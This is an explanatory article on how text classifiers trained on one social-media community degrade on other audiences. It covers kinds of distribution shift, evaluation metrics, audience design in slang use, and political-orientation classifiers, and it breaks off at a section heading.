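# Text classifiers outside the community they were trained in: distribution shift in social media language

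## What does it mean for a classifier to leave the community it was trained in?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to a category, such as spam or not spam, Democrat or Republican, hateful or harmless. Researchers and platforms use classifiers on social media because nobody can read all the posts. Most classifiers learn from examples, which often come from a single community, such as a party's politicians, a parents' forum, or one subreddit (a topic board on the discussion site Reddit). The developers then run the classifier on posts that other people wrote for other readers. The gap between the two kinds of text is a case of distribution shift, which is any difference between the statistics of the data a classifier learned from (its source) and those of the data it has to label (its target).

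### How a classifier learns

A classifier is trained on pairs of a text x and its correct label y. The program turns each text into features, which are properties that serve as evidence, such as a word, a punctuation habit or a pattern that a neural network has learned. A simple classifier gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a post and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit the labels as closely as possible. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (Michel, 2021) describes this as approximating P(y|x), the probability of a label given a text, by minimizing the average error on a finite set of examples.

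This procedure does not distinguish a feature that reflects what the developer cares about from one that merely correlates with it in the examples. Suppose the members of a parents' forum abbreviate "dear son" to "DS". The classifier will give "DS" a large weight for "parent", which is correct within the forum. On a gaming board, "DS" refers to a handheld console. Low error on the examples is good evidence of low error on new texts only if the new texts come from the same distribution.

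### Membership as a label

Labelling is the most laborious part of building a training set. For *Party Prediction for Twitter* (2023), two political science graduate students read the profiles of 1,000 users from each party, and a third settled their disagreements. Using community membership as the label takes almost no work by comparison. In *ASIA* (2021), Koschate, Naserian and colleagues labelled posts "parent" or "feminist" according to whether they came from a forum for parents or one for feminists, so nobody had to read them. In-community data consists of posts like these, which people write inside one community and mostly for its members.

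Such a label is more reliable in some communities than in others. Gaba and De Cristofaro (2026), in *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education*, checked 100 random posts from the subreddit r/teachers and found that in 94% of them the writer explicitly identified as an educator. In 50 posts from two student subreddits, 88% of the writers identified as students. Only one coder made each check, but membership looks like a decent label here, since a post without such a statement may still come from a teacher.

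The problem looks much worse in mental health. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MATCHA*, collected posts from communities for seven disorders on the Chinese platform Weibo, then searched for users who had given explicit evidence, such as a diagnosis, prescription or hospital stay. Only 8.9% of users in the autism communities had done so, and 28.6% in those for generalised anxiety, the highest share of the seven. The others may have the disorder and not mention it, or they may be relatives or just curious. For autism and ADHD, the team also accepted reports by family members, so some of the "positive" authors are writing about somebody else.

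The label "depression" can record different facts in different datasets. It may mean that a post appeared in a depression forum (a community label), that its author disclosed a diagnosis (an author label), or that a clinician read the post and found signs of depression in it (a content label). The review *Large Language Models in Mental Health* (2026) finds both clinicians' labels and self-disclosure in use. If a person with depression posts about football, the post is positive under the author label and negative under the content label, and both labels are correct. Some studies need only the community label. *Style Matters! Investigating Linguistic Style in Online Communities* (2022) pools all the comments that a community posted in a month into one document and predicts which of nine communities it came from, because the aim is to describe the style of communities, not individuals. Errors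 arise when someone trains a classifier on one kind of label and interprets its output as another.

A classifier trained on membership labels can also learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the source only because of how the developers collected the data. Koschate and colleagues warn that two separate groups may differ in age, education or personality, and in what they talk about, so a classifier can tell their posts apart without learning anything about group identity itself. They add that a person can belong to a group without writing as a member of it at that moment.

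### Three kinds of shift

A classifier used outside the community it was trained in may receive mixed-audience text, which members of several groups or the general public can be expected to read. More broadly, it may receive cross-context text, which is any post from a different community, platform, period or social situation. The same author may write differently in a new context because people adjust their language to the readers they expect, which linguists call audience design.

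To say what has changed, it helps to write P(x,y) for the probability that a randomly drawn post has text x and label y. This joint distribution splits in two equivalent ways:

P(x,y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y)

P(x) is the distribution of texts, P(y) is the share of each class, and P(x|y) is the distribution of texts within a class. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) sorts shifts by which of these distributions differ between source and target.

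**Covariate shift** is a change in P(x), the mix of texts, while P(y|x), the right label for any given text, stays the same. González and colleagues give the example of a classifier that tracks opinions about a politician on Twitter. In 2017 the platform raised its limit from 140 to 280 characters, and longer tweets became common, though length by itself made no tweet more or less favourable. Such a shift can still cause errors because the classifier only approximates P(y|x), and the approximation is poor for kinds of text that were rare in training.

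**Prevalence shift** is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays the same. For *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022), researchers gathered comments that subreddit moderators had removed and added the same number of comments that had stayed up. Half of the training data therefore broke the rules, a far larger share than in an ordinary thread. The rule-breaking comments may look just the same in both places, but the probability that a given comment breaks the rules is different, because of Bayes' rule:

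odds of the label given the text = (how much likelier the text is in that class) × (odds of the class)

If the share of comments that break the rules falls from one in two to one in twenty, the odds that a random comment breaks them fall from 1:1 to 1:19. A comment that had a 95% chance of breaking the rules in the balanced data now has a 50% chance.

**Concept shift** occurs when the same text deserves a different label or signals a different group. Michel cites words such as "queer", which outsiders have used as an insult and members of the group have reclaimed. Even human annotators struggle to tell whether a post containing such a word is toxic without knowing who wrote it. "DS" on the gaming board is a milder case.

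Prevalence shift and concept shift both change P(y|x), so they can look alike. But prevalence shift multiplies the odds for every text by the same factor, so a single correction fixes them all. Concept shift changes the odds for some texts but not others, and the old data can't be used to predict which. González and colleagues call concept shift the hardest kind for this reason, and expect any remedy to need further learning, possibly with new labelled examples.

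The terminology in the literature is inconsistent (prevalence shift alone has at least eight names), and real cases rarely involve only one kind of shift. Moving a classifier from a parents' forum to a general feed changes the topics, lowers the share of parents and changes what some words indicate. The drop in accuracy alone doesn't show how much each change contributed.

### Why a random split cannot reveal them

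The usual test is to set aside a random portion of the labelled posts, train the classifier on the rest and score it on the portion set aside. Because the split is random, both portions have the same P(x,y), apart from chance differences. They have the same mix of texts and the same share of each class, and every word has the same meaning in both, so a shortcut that works in one also works in the other. The score is a fair estimate of performance on more posts from that forum in that period, but it does not measure performance elsewhere.

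Repeating the procedure with more splits makes the estimate steadier, but it remains an estimate of the wrong quantity, as Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) point out in *Model validation in machine learning*. They construct an example with 30 people and 20 brain recordings from each. Accuracy is 97.0% when recordings from the same person fall on both sides of the split, and 71.0% when the test uses only people who are absent from training. A forum in which each member has written 20 posts has the same structure, with personal turns of phrase in place of brain signals.

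A random split can overestimate accuracy even on new text of the same general kind. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, compared random splits with fresh samples on seven language tasks. In one, the model had to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. It made 81% fewer errors than random guessing on a random split, but only 45% fewer on new books. For predicting the emoji in a tweet, the reduction was 12.5% on a random split and 9.1% on tweets from a later day. Zhang and Li (2022), in *Time Will Change Things*, trained classifiers on the earliest 40% of a set of tweets about COVID-19 and tested them on later ones. Accuracy declined as the discussion moved from masks and symptoms towards Donald Trump. These models are now several generations old, but the argument about random splits doesn't depend on the model, because it concerns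 only how the test posts were drawn.

*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) concludes that no train-test split is right for every purpose and that the split should be chosen to fit the purpose. A classifier that will be used in a new community has to be tested on a community that was not in its training data.

### What the scores measure

Most evaluation metrics depend on a threshold, the score above which the classifier labels a post positive. The table uses a worked example from Baygin and colleagues, in which one classifier with one threshold labels two sets of cases. The positives look the same in both sets, as do the negatives, and only their proportions differ.

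| Measure | Meaning | 50% positive | 5% positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Share of all posts that get the correct label | 82.0% | 94.6% |
| Precision | Share of flagged posts that are positive | 94.4% | 47.2% |
| Recall | Share of positive posts that the classifier flags | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall, low if either is low | 79.1% | 55.7% |
| AUC | Chance that a random positive scores above a random negative | 0.934 | 0.934 |
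| Average precision | Area under the curve of precision against recall, over all thresholds | 0.918 | 0.463 |

Recall and AUC do not depend on prevalence, but the other four measures do. Accuracy rises in the second set, though a program that never flagged anything would score even higher, at 95%. Average precision needs a baseline because a random ranking scores about the prevalence of the class, which is 0.5 in the first set and 0.05 in the second. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) says that whether dependence on prevalence is a flaw depends on context. A moderator working through flagged posts needs precision at the real prevalence. AUC is more useful for comparing two communities, because if it falls from source to target, something other than prevalence has changed.

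Many papers report macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes, reasoning that it treats classes equally. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that it still changes with class prevalence. A second formula is also called macro F1, and the two scores can differ by as much as 0.5.

A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match how often posts are actually positive. For example, about 80% of the posts it scores at 0.8 should be positive. A classifier can rank posts perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Calibration also depends on prevalence, the share of posts that are positive, so a classifier that is well calibrated in the community it was trained in will generally become poorly calibrated when that share changes.

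### Reliable for what?

"Does it work outside the community?" has no answer until someone names the decision, the posts and the error rate they can accept. Take the classifier in the table and the set with 5% positives. It flags 7.2% of the posts. A moderator who deletes everything it flags will be wrong more than half the time. A researcher who only wants to know how common such posts are can use the same output, with a standard correction that González and colleagues describe:

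true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

The false positive rate, the share of negatives that the classifier flags, is 4% here, and (7.2 − 4) / (68 − 4) gives 5%, exactly the right figure. The classifier is therefore fine for this job, though useless for the other. But the researcher's correction uses a recall and false positive rate measured on labelled source data, so it is sound only if both rates are the same for the people whose posts are now being counted. Under pure prevalence shift, they are. If the new people use different words, or use the same words to mean something else, the rates may change, and the researcher can't tell from the flagged posts alone whether they have.

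## How does a change of audience change the words a classifier relies on?

A classifier's recall and false positive rate depend on how often each group uses the words it relies on, and people use those words at different rates with different audiences. The same person may write "gonna" to a friend and "going to" in a job application, and on social media both styles can appear under one account. Whether this hurts a classifier depends on which words people adjust and whether different groups adjust them in the same way.

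### Audience design

Bell's *Language style as audience design* (1984) gives the standard account of this adjustment in speech. It argues that people vary their style mainly in response to whoever is listening. In *The Guidebook to Sociolinguistics*, Bell recounts that the idea came from two New Zealand radio stations that shared a studio and a set of newscasters. One was the national station, with a higher-status audience, and the other served a local community. Bell counted how often each newscaster voiced the "t" in words like "writer", so that it sounded like "rider". All four newscasters shifted considerably and consistently between the stations. The studio, genre and mix of topics stayed the same, so the difference in audience was the most likely cause.

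Bell ranks listeners by how close they are to the conversation. The addressee is the person the speaker is talking to. An auditor is a recognised member of the group whom the speaker isn't addressing, an overhearer is someone outside the group whom the speaker knows is there, and an eavesdropper is someone the speaker doesn't know about. Bell hypothesises that each role affects the speaker's style less than the next closest role does, and that an eavesdropper can't affect it at all. In one of his examples, a speaker of Hawaiian creole shifted sharply towards standard English when addressing a researcher, and about half as far when the researcher only sat in. On a social network, the person who gets a reply is the addressee, the followers who see it are auditors or overhearers, and the researcher who downloads it years later is an eavesdropper.

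Bell also proposes that a person's range of styles reflects the differences between groups. If young people use a feature more than old people do, then everybody should use it more when talking to the young. His direct evidence was thin and came from recordings of one woman, who used more of the vowels favoured by women when she was talking to women. If he is right, the features that developers want for identifying the writer's group also partly reflect the reader's group. Inside a community, the writer and reader belong to the same group, so developers can't separate the two influences using the training data.

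Speakers also respond to what they believe about their listeners. Bell describes an experiment in which Thai speakers used more Chinese-influenced vowels with an ethnic Chinese listener than with an ethnic Thai one, even though both listeners were native speakers of standard Thai.

Some features, which linguists call indicators, differ between groups but hardly change with the audience. The linguist Peter Trudgill found one by comparing his own speech with that of ten people he had interviewed in Norwich. His use of the glottal stop in words like "butter" ranged from 30% to 98%, following theirs. The ten differed just as widely on one vowel, but his pronunciation of it stayed virtually the same. Indicators would be ideal features for a classifier that has to work with any audience. Bell estimates that only one or two features in ten are indicators, but he was counting pronunciations, so the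 share among written words may be different. Posts from a single forum don't reveal which features are indicators, because they all have much the same audience.

### Slang, hashtags and mentions on Twitter

Twitter let researchers test the theory on written words because users could influence who saw a tweet. A tweet that began with another user's name appeared by default only to the two of them and to people who followed both. A hashtag put the tweet in a public stream that anyone could browse. Umashanthi Pavalanathan and Jacob Eisenstein used these conventions in a 2015 study, which Pavalanathan (2018) details in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Stylistic Variation in Online Writing*.

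The study started from 114 million location-tagged tweets that 2.77 million users in the United States posted between 2009 and 2012. It used two word lists, one of regional words, such as "jawn" in Philadelphia and "mayne" in Houston, and one of 94 general Twitter abbreviations and slang words, such as "smh" and "cuz". For each sampled tweet with a listed word, the study sampled another by the same author without any. This largely rules out the possibility that people who use more slang simply use more mentions. Because half of the sampled tweets contain a listed word by design, the results give relative odds and don't show how often people use slang. The table compares each kind of tweet with tweets that have no hashtag or mention, after adjusting for length.

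| Kind of tweet | Odds of a regional word | Odds of Twitter slang |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Begins with a mention | +33% | +50% |
| Has a mention further in | +40% | +40% |
| Begins with a hashtag | −33% | −31% |
| Has a hashtag further in | −4% | −7% |

The effects are in the directions Bell would predict, but their sizes fit less neatly. Twice as many tweets in the sample had a hashtag later in the text as had one at the start, and for the later hashtags the effect is close to zero. A mention in the middle of a tweet didn't restrict who could see it, yet it was associated with about as much extra slang as a mention at the start. So people seem to respond more to who they have in mind than to how many people could read the tweet.

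Writers were even more likely to use slang when they mentioned somebody from the same metropolitan area. In tweets that began with such a mention, the odds of a regional word rose by a further 9%. In Georgia Tech's *How Hashtags and @ Symbols Affect Language on Twitter*, Eisenstein suggests that regional words stay regional because people use them mostly in messages that only locals will read. This makes it harder to guess a writer's city from a public post, where writers use the most telling words less often.

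### Audience or topic?

A word can also become rarer because people are talking about something else. Shoemark, Kirby and Goldwater (2017), in *Topic and audience effects on distinctively Scottish vocabulary usage in Twitter data*, give the example of "masel", a Scottish form of "myself". If it is rarer in tweets with hashtags, people may be avoiding Scots in public, or they may be talking about themselves less. To tell these apart, they took 50 words that have both a Scottish and a standard form, such as "fitba" and "football", and counted which form people chose. A tweet that doesn't mention football has no effect on the count for that word. They also sorted the tweets by topic and gave every user and every word its own baseline rate in their model.

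The analysis covered two groups of a little over 10,000 users each, with tweets from August to October 2014. Users in one group had tagged at least one tweet with a location in Scotland, and users in the other had used a hashtag about that year's referendum on Scottish independence. The table shows how the odds of choosing the Scottish form changed in a model that included both audience and topic.

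| Change in the tweet | Location taggers | Referendum hashtag users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Begins with a mention | +27% | −7% |
| Has a mention further in | −4% (could be chance) | −37% |
| Has a hashtag | −15% | +8% |
| Lifestyle instead of chitchat | −10% | −5% |
| Politics instead of chitchat | −26% | −40% |

Topic affected the use of Scots in the same direction in both groups, but the effect of audience differed between them. The location taggers behaved much like the Americans in the earlier study, while the referendum users wrote slightly more Scots with a hashtag and less with a mention. Shoemark and colleagues suggest that a hashtag can narrow an audience as well as widen it, since somebody who adds #indyref is addressing people who care about Scotland. They then tried treating the referendum as a separate topic, which should have accounted for some of the hashtag effect if people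 simply wrote more Scots about independence. The audience effects didn't change, and the researchers had no clear explanation.

For somebody who wants to run a classifier, the raw rates in this study matter more than the adjusted ones, because they reflect the whole change in the text, whatever caused it. Scottish forms made up 2.4% of the location taggers' choices in ordinary tweets and 1.4% in tweets with a hashtag. Among the referendum users, the rates were 1.0% and 0.5%. Scottish forms were thus 40 to 50% rarer in tweets with hashtags, although the adjusted effect of a hashtag was modest in one group and slightly positive in the other. Most of the drop came from who uses hashtags, which words they need and what they write about.

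Scottish words also carry some information about politics. Shoemark (2020), in *Discovering and analysing lexical variation in social media text*, reports that people who favoured pro-independence hashtags used more Scottish words than people who favoured anti-independence ones, but both groups used fewer Scottish words when discussing politics than in everyday chitchat. A classifier that treated Scots as a sign of support for independence would therefore have less evidence to use in political tweets than in chitchat.

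### One post for every reader

A Facebook post may reach a cousin, a manager and an old school friend at once. Researchers call this merging of separate audiences context collapse. Audience design doesn't predict how a writer will respond to it. The writer might aim each post at different readers, and so vary a lot from post to post, or might use one style acceptable to everyone.

Gil-Lopez, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *One Size Fits All*, looked for these patterns among 6,378 Facebook users who had posted regularly for a year from April 2010. They measured how divided each person's network was:

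heterogeneity = 1 − L / [g(g − 1)/2]

Here g is the number of friends a person has and L is the number of friendships among them. If a person has 100 friends, they form 4,950 pairs, and if 200 of those pairs are Facebook friends, the heterogeneity is 0.96, which was about typical. The team then removed the part of this score that network size could predict.

To measure style, they calculated the monthly percentages of function words (such as "you" and "anyway"), words about thinking, and informal language in each person's writing. They measured variation in style as the standard deviation of each percentage over the twelve months. People with more divided networks varied less on all three measures. People with larger networks varied less on two of them, although the team had predicted more variation. Both results fit the idea of a single safe style. But the effects are tiny. People whose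 networks were one standard deviation more divided showed roughly a tenth of a standard deviation less variation, or an even smaller difference. Pooling a month of posts also makes it impossible to tell whether anyone adapted a particular post to particular readers.

People with divided networks posted more often, they used "I" and "my" more, and a larger share of their emotional words was negative, so they didn't become more guarded in general. Gil-Lopez and colleagues had predicted the opposite for both pronouns and emotion. A mixed audience therefore doesn't necessarily make all writing bland. The words most useful to a classifier are the ones that mark a group, and the researchers didn't count those separately.

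### The same word in another community

So far the words have kept their meaning and only their frequency has changed. On Reddit, many words also mean different things in different places. Lucy and Bamman (2021), in *Characterizing English Variation across Social Media Communities with BERT*, sampled 80,000 comments from each of 474 subreddits to find out which. They used BERT, a language model from 2018 that represents each occurrence of a word as a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. Occurrences with similar meanings tend to have similar numbers. For each of about 13,000 common words and symbols, the researchers grouped 500 occurrences into senses and then matched all the others to the nearest sense. They scored how specific a sense n is to a subreddit s with this formula:

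score = log[P(n|s) / P(n)] / −log P(n,s)

The score is 0 if the sense is as common in the subreddit as elsewhere, and it rises towards 1 as the sense and the subreddit get closer to always occurring together. In r/elitedangerous, a "python" is a spaceship. In r/libertarian, "nap" stands for the non-aggression principle. "Ow" is a video game in one subreddit, a clothing brand in another and a film's opening weekend in a third.

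Counting words would miss some of these. Lucy and Bamman also scored words by frequency, and treated the top 2% of each score as specific to a community. In r/libertarian, "nap" scored 0.351 for meaning, well above the cut-off of 0.180, but only 0.185 for frequency, below the cut-off of 0.304.

As a check, they collected glossaries that members of 57 subreddits had written for newcomers. About 31% of the scored glossary words ranked in the top 2% for meaning, roughly 15 times the share expected by chance. The method also made mistakes. In r/childfree, "spawn" means other people's children, but the model assigned it the gaming sense, the creation of characters or items. A classifier built on BERT could make the same mistake. Even a model that separates the senses perfectly has no labeled examples of a sense that never occurs in its training posts, so any label it predicts from that sense is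 a guess.

A word's sentiment can also differ. Lucy and Bamman cite work by Yang and Eisenstein, who used the social ties between Twitter users to account for words like "sick", which is praise in "this sick beat" and a complaint in "I feel tired and sick".

The subreddits with the most distinctive language were medium-sized, with active, loyal members who often replied to each other. These subreddits are attractive sources of training data because members write a lot and membership is meaningful. But a classifier trained on them is also likely to learn the most vocabulary that it can't use elsewhere.

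### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. Groups A and B each have a forum, and the two forums contain the same number of posts. A certain word, the marker, appears in 30% of the posts in A's forum and in 5% of those in B's. The likelihood ratio is the rate in A divided by the rate in B, which is 6. A simple classifier uses the natural logarithm of this ratio, 1.79, as the marker's weight, because the logarithms of independent pieces of evidence can be added:

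log odds of A = log(posts by A / posts by B) + sum of the log likelihood ratios

The groups are the same size, so the first term is 0. A post that contains the marker and no other evidence has log odds of 1.79, or an 86% chance that its author belongs to A.

The same people then write for a mixed audience. A's members cut the marker to 6% of their posts, while B's members stay at 5%. In another version, B's members also quote the marker to mock A, and it appears in 12% of their posts.

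| Setting | A's rate | B's rate | Likelihood ratio | Log | True chance that a post with the marker is by A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The two forums | 30% | 5% | 6.0 | 1.79 | 86% |
| Mixed audience | 6% | 5% | 1.2 | 0.18 | 55% |
| Mixed audience, with mockery | 6% | 12% | 0.5 | −0.69 | 33% |

The classifier adds 1.79 and outputs 86% in all three settings because it still uses the rates from its training data. The groups are equal in size in every setting, so this is concept shift, not prevalence shift.

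Most posts don't contain the marker, and its absence affects the score too. In the forums, 70% of A's posts and 95% of B's lack it, so a post without it gets log(0.70/0.95), or −0.31. Many classifiers add weights only for the words that are present, but the constant they add them to already includes the penalty for absence. For the mixed audience the correct penalty is log(0.94/0.95), or −0.01, but the classifier still subtracts 0.31 from the scores of the 94% of A's posts that lack the marker.

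One penalty of that size has little effect, but the penalties add up. Suppose the classifier relies on 20 independent markers that all have these rates. In A's forum, fewer than one post in a thousand contains none of the 20. When A's members write for the mixed audience, they leave out more of their in-group vocabulary, and 29% of their posts contain none. For each of those posts, the 20 penalties add up to −6.1, which the classifier converts to a 99.8% chance that the author belongs to B. The correct figure is 55%.

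### Four ways a feature can fail

A feature vanishes when both groups almost stop using it. If the marker fell to 0.6% of A's posts and 0.1% of B's, the ratio would still be 6 and the weight of 1.79 would still be right, but the marker would hardly ever appear and nearly every post would receive the penalty for lacking it. Hashtags that politicians use but ordinary supporters never type would fail this way. Community slang might also fail this way in posts written with the help of software. Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, gave four language models the openings of Reddit posts and YouTube captions from richer and poorer communities, and the models' continuations only partly matched each community's style.

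A feature weakens when the ratio between the groups' rates moves closer to 1, as it does for the mixed audience. This happens only if the groups change by different factors. If A and B both halved their use of the marker, to 15% and 2.5%, the ratio would remain 6. Groups can react differently to the same change. In the Scottish data, a hashtag lowered the odds of a Scottish form by 15% in one group and raised them by 8% in the other. Together those two shifts would change a likelihood ratio by about a quarter, whereas the ratio in the invented example falls to a fifth of its old value. The average shift over many real words is therefore much smaller than the shift in the example, though individual words may move further and a classifier adds up the effects of hundreds of them.

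The way researchers find users can make a word less useful to a classifier, even if nobody changes how they write. Pavalanathan found that people who tagged their tweets by GPS were younger and used regional slang 1.5 times as often as people who only named their city in their profile.

A feature reverses when the other group comes to use it more. This can happen through mockery, or more broadly when people deliberately borrow the language of a group they don't belong to, a practice Bell describes. In one of Bell's cases, Moroccan teenagers in Belgium take on the Antwerp dialect, which people there usually associate with anti-immigrant racists. A classifier that had learned this association would group the teenagers with the racists. Reclaimed slurs reverse in the other direction, from an insult to a sign of belonging. Reversal does more damage than the loss of a feature, because the classifier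 would do better without the word. In the invented example, the marker raises the average score of A's posts above that of B's by 0.52 in the forums and by 0.02 before the mixed audience. With mockery, it pushes A's average 0.13 below B's. The 12% behind that last figure is a guess, and it is unclear how often mockery reaches that level in practice.

In the remaining failure, the feature indicated a post's topic rather than its author's group from the start. Suppose 60% of the posts in A's forum and 10% of those in B's are about childcare. Members of both groups use the word "nursery" in half of their posts about childcare and in no others. The word then appears in 30% of A's posts and 5% of B's, the same rates as the marker, although the two groups write about childcare in the same way. In a public thread about childcare, "nursery" gives no evidence of which group the writer belongs to,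 but the classifier still adds 1.79 for A.

Pavalanathan tested a classifier that guessed which of ten American cities a Twitter user lived in. It did best on men and on older users. Older men often named local places and sports teams, which were apparently better clues than the slang of younger users. Such names are fair evidence of where someone lives, but they help only when people are talking about their city or its teams.

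Developers can look for topic shortcuts before they use the classifier outside the forum, by comparing the groups within a single topic or, like Shoemark and colleagues, by comparing two forms of the same word. Keeping only features of style, such as pronouns and punctuation, removes many topic words, but style also changes with the audience. The other failures depend on the new audience. A researcher can tell from unlabelled posts that a marker has become rarer, but not whether its likelihood ratio has changed. If the marker appears in 5.5% of all posts, the rates in the two groups could be 6% and 5%, as in the example, or 9.4% and 1.6%, which would leave the ratio at about 6. To find out, the researcher needs posts from the new setting by people whose group is already clear.

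## Can a classifier trained on the politically vocal place ordinary users?

Politicians are convenient to train a classifier on because their party is public, and people who name their party in their profile are nearly as convenient. By 2013 researchers had used such accounts to build classifiers that told Republicans from Democrats on Twitter with up to 95% accuracy. But pollsters and social scientists mostly want to classify people who mention politics occasionally and never say which side they are on. In *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, Cohen and Ruths (2013) measured how much worse the same methods do on such people. They included their own earlier work among the papers they considered too optimistic.

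### Three kinds of Twitter user

In May 2012, Cohen and Ruths collected the latest 1,000 tweets from each user they studied. Their first set contains 397 governors, senators and representatives. The second contains 1,837 "active" users whose profiles declare a party or ideology. They found possible members of the second set with a keyword search, then checked the results by hand to remove people who had written things like "Can't stand liberals!"

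The third set, the "modest" users, took much more work. Cohen and Ruths started with 10,000 Americans whose profiles mentioned no party and no partisan hashtag. Each person's politics had to be judged from their tweets, but reading 1,000 tweets per person was impractical, so the researchers found each user's few political tweets by searching for hashtags that politicians used. They classed a hashtag as partisan if one party used it at least 75 times more than the other, and as neutral if it appeared more than 50 times in the politicians' tweets but was not partisan. For each user, they kept up to ten tweets that contained a neutral hashtag. Five paid crowd workers then judged each of 1,500 users, and a user entered the set if at least three agreed on a party.

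The neutral hashtags matter because partisan ones would have made the test too easy. A search for partisan hashtags finds people who tweet like politicians, and the matching tweets contain a strong clue to their party. Even so, the modest users may be easier to place than most people, since about four in five of the 1,500 were excluded because the workers couldn't agree on their party.

The classifier was a support vector machine, a standard method that learns a boundary between two classes. Its features included the words, phrases, hashtags and mentions most typical of each party. Cohen and Ruths first trained and tested it within each set, always using different users for training and testing.

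| Users | Republicans / Democrats | Always guessing the larger party | Accuracy | Tweets with a highly partisan hashtag | Overlap between the parties' topics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politicians | 203 / 194 | 51% | 91% | 44% | 37% |
| Active | 860 / 977 | 53% | 84% | 32% | 48% |
| Modest | 105 / 157 | 60% | 68% | 24% | 61% |

The 68% for modest users is only eight points above the 60% that a program would score by always answering "Democrat". With 262 users, chance alone could move the 68% by about six points either way.

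The last two columns suggest why. "Highly partisan" here means the quarter of a set's hashtags that best separate the two parties. If users had no preference among hashtags, these would appear in about 25% of tweets, and among modest users they do. The topics of modest Republicans and modest Democrats also overlap far more than those of politicians. #obamacare ranked 5th among politicians, 128th among active users and 4,113th among modest users. This is mostly the first of the four ways a feature can fail, since the partisan vocabulary disappears.

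None of these figures measures transfer, though people sometimes read the last one that way. The classifier that scored 68% was trained on other modest users.

### The cross-set results

Cohen and Ruths measured transfer by training a classifier on all the users in one set and running it on another. This is their table, with the within-set scores on the diagonal.

| | Politicians | Active | Modest |
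| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politicians | 91% | 72% | 66% |
| Active | 62% | 84% | 69% |
| Modest | 54% | 57% | 68% |

Cohen and Ruths report these results inconsistently. In the introduction, they write that the classifier trained on politicians got only 11% of modest users right, and later that the transferred classifiers do much worse than random guessing. But all six transfer scores in their table lie between 54% and 72%. The 11% is also hard to believe. In a two-way choice, reversing that classifier's answers would make it right 89% of the time, 21 points better than the classifier trained on modest users. For that to happen, the words that mark one side among politicians would have to mark the other side among the public almost without exception.

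The publisher's page for Cohen and Ruths shows no correction. The paper also has smaller slips, such as giving the modest set 327 users in the text and 262 in the table of datasets. The table of results is the better guide because it is at least plausible, but its labels don't make clear whether the rows are the training sets or the test sets.

The rows are probably the training sets. Cohen and Ruths remark that the politician-trained classifier does just as badly on active users as on modest ones, and that the same is true of the other two classifiers. The gaps between each classifier's two transfer scores are 6, 7 and 3 points if the rows are training sets, and 8, 15 and 3 if the columns are. Reading the rows as training sets also means that the worst classifier comes from the smallest set, which has the least certain labels, and that makes sense. However, the remark comes from the same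 text as the 11%, so it can't settle which reading is right.

Whether the table's rows or its columns are the training sets, a classifier that labels 91% of politicians correctly is at least 19 points less accurate on active users and at least 25 points less accurate on modest ones. The cause of the drop on modest users depends on which are the training sets. If the rows are, the politician-trained classifier scores 66% on modest users, only two points below the classifier trained on modest users, so nearly all of the drop would come from modest users being hard for any classifier. If the columns are, it scores 54%, which is 14 points below the classifier trained on modest users and worse than always guessing "Democrat".

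The classifiers had few features in common. The politician and active classifiers shared 18% of their combined features, the active and modest ones 23%, and the politician and modest ones only 9%. These percentages somewhat exaggerate the difference, because each classifier kept only its highest-ranked features, and a word that ranked just below the cutoff for one classifier counts as not shared.

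### Users who told a survey where they stood

Crowd workers had labeled the modest users' politics without asking the users themselves. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues (2017) object that such labels may not match reality. They paid 3,938 American Twitter users to fill in a survey and share their account names. Participants placed themselves on a seven-point scale from very conservative to very liberal, and the researchers excluded 399 who chose "apathetic" or "other". For comparison with earlier work, they also gathered 13,651 users who followed four well-known politicians on one side and none of the four on the other.

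One of their classifiers used only 234 political words. The table gives its AUC for telling conservatives from liberals, first when it was trained on the same kind of users it was tested on, and then when it was trained on the politicians' followers.

| Users to be told apart | Political words per 1,000 (conservatives / liberals) | AUC, trained on the same kind of users | AUC, trained on politicians' followers |
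| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politicians' followers | 26.4 / 29.5 | 0.972 | (the same) |
| Very conservative and very liberal | 7.6 / 7.6 | 0.785 | 0.766 |
| Conservative and liberal | 5.5 / 5.1 | 0.679 | 0.677 |
| Moderately conservative and moderately liberal | 4.2 / 4.6 | 0.590 | 0.625 |

The scores fall steeply down both AUC columns but differ little between them. For the moderately conservative and moderately liberal users, the classifier trained on politicians' followers is slightly better, perhaps because it had over ten times as much training data. So for these features, transfer barely lowers the AUC. Prediction is difficult because most people give little evidence of their politics. Even people who call themselves very conservative or very liberal use political words less than a third as often as the politicians' followers do. This supports, but doesn't prove, the first reading of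 Cohen and Ruths's table.

Transfer does lower performance when the classifier uses a broader set of features. When Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues used 500 clusters of related words from all topics, the classifier trained on politicians' followers scored 0.708 on very conservative and very liberal users, while one trained on the same kind of users scored 0.785. For moderately conservative and moderately liberal users, the two scores were 0.571 and 0.581. The score for moderates was already low without transfer, so it had little room to fall.

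A two-way classifier also has no correct answer for people in the middle of the scale. The team's best method for predicting all seven positions was right 27.6% of the time, compared with 19.6% for always choosing the most common position. Most of its errors were only one step away. The true moderates used just 3.6 political words per 1,000, the fewest of any group, and had hardly any distinctive vocabulary. Averages over a whole population may still be useful at this accuracy, but a label for an individual moderate is unreliable.

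### Partisans in different places

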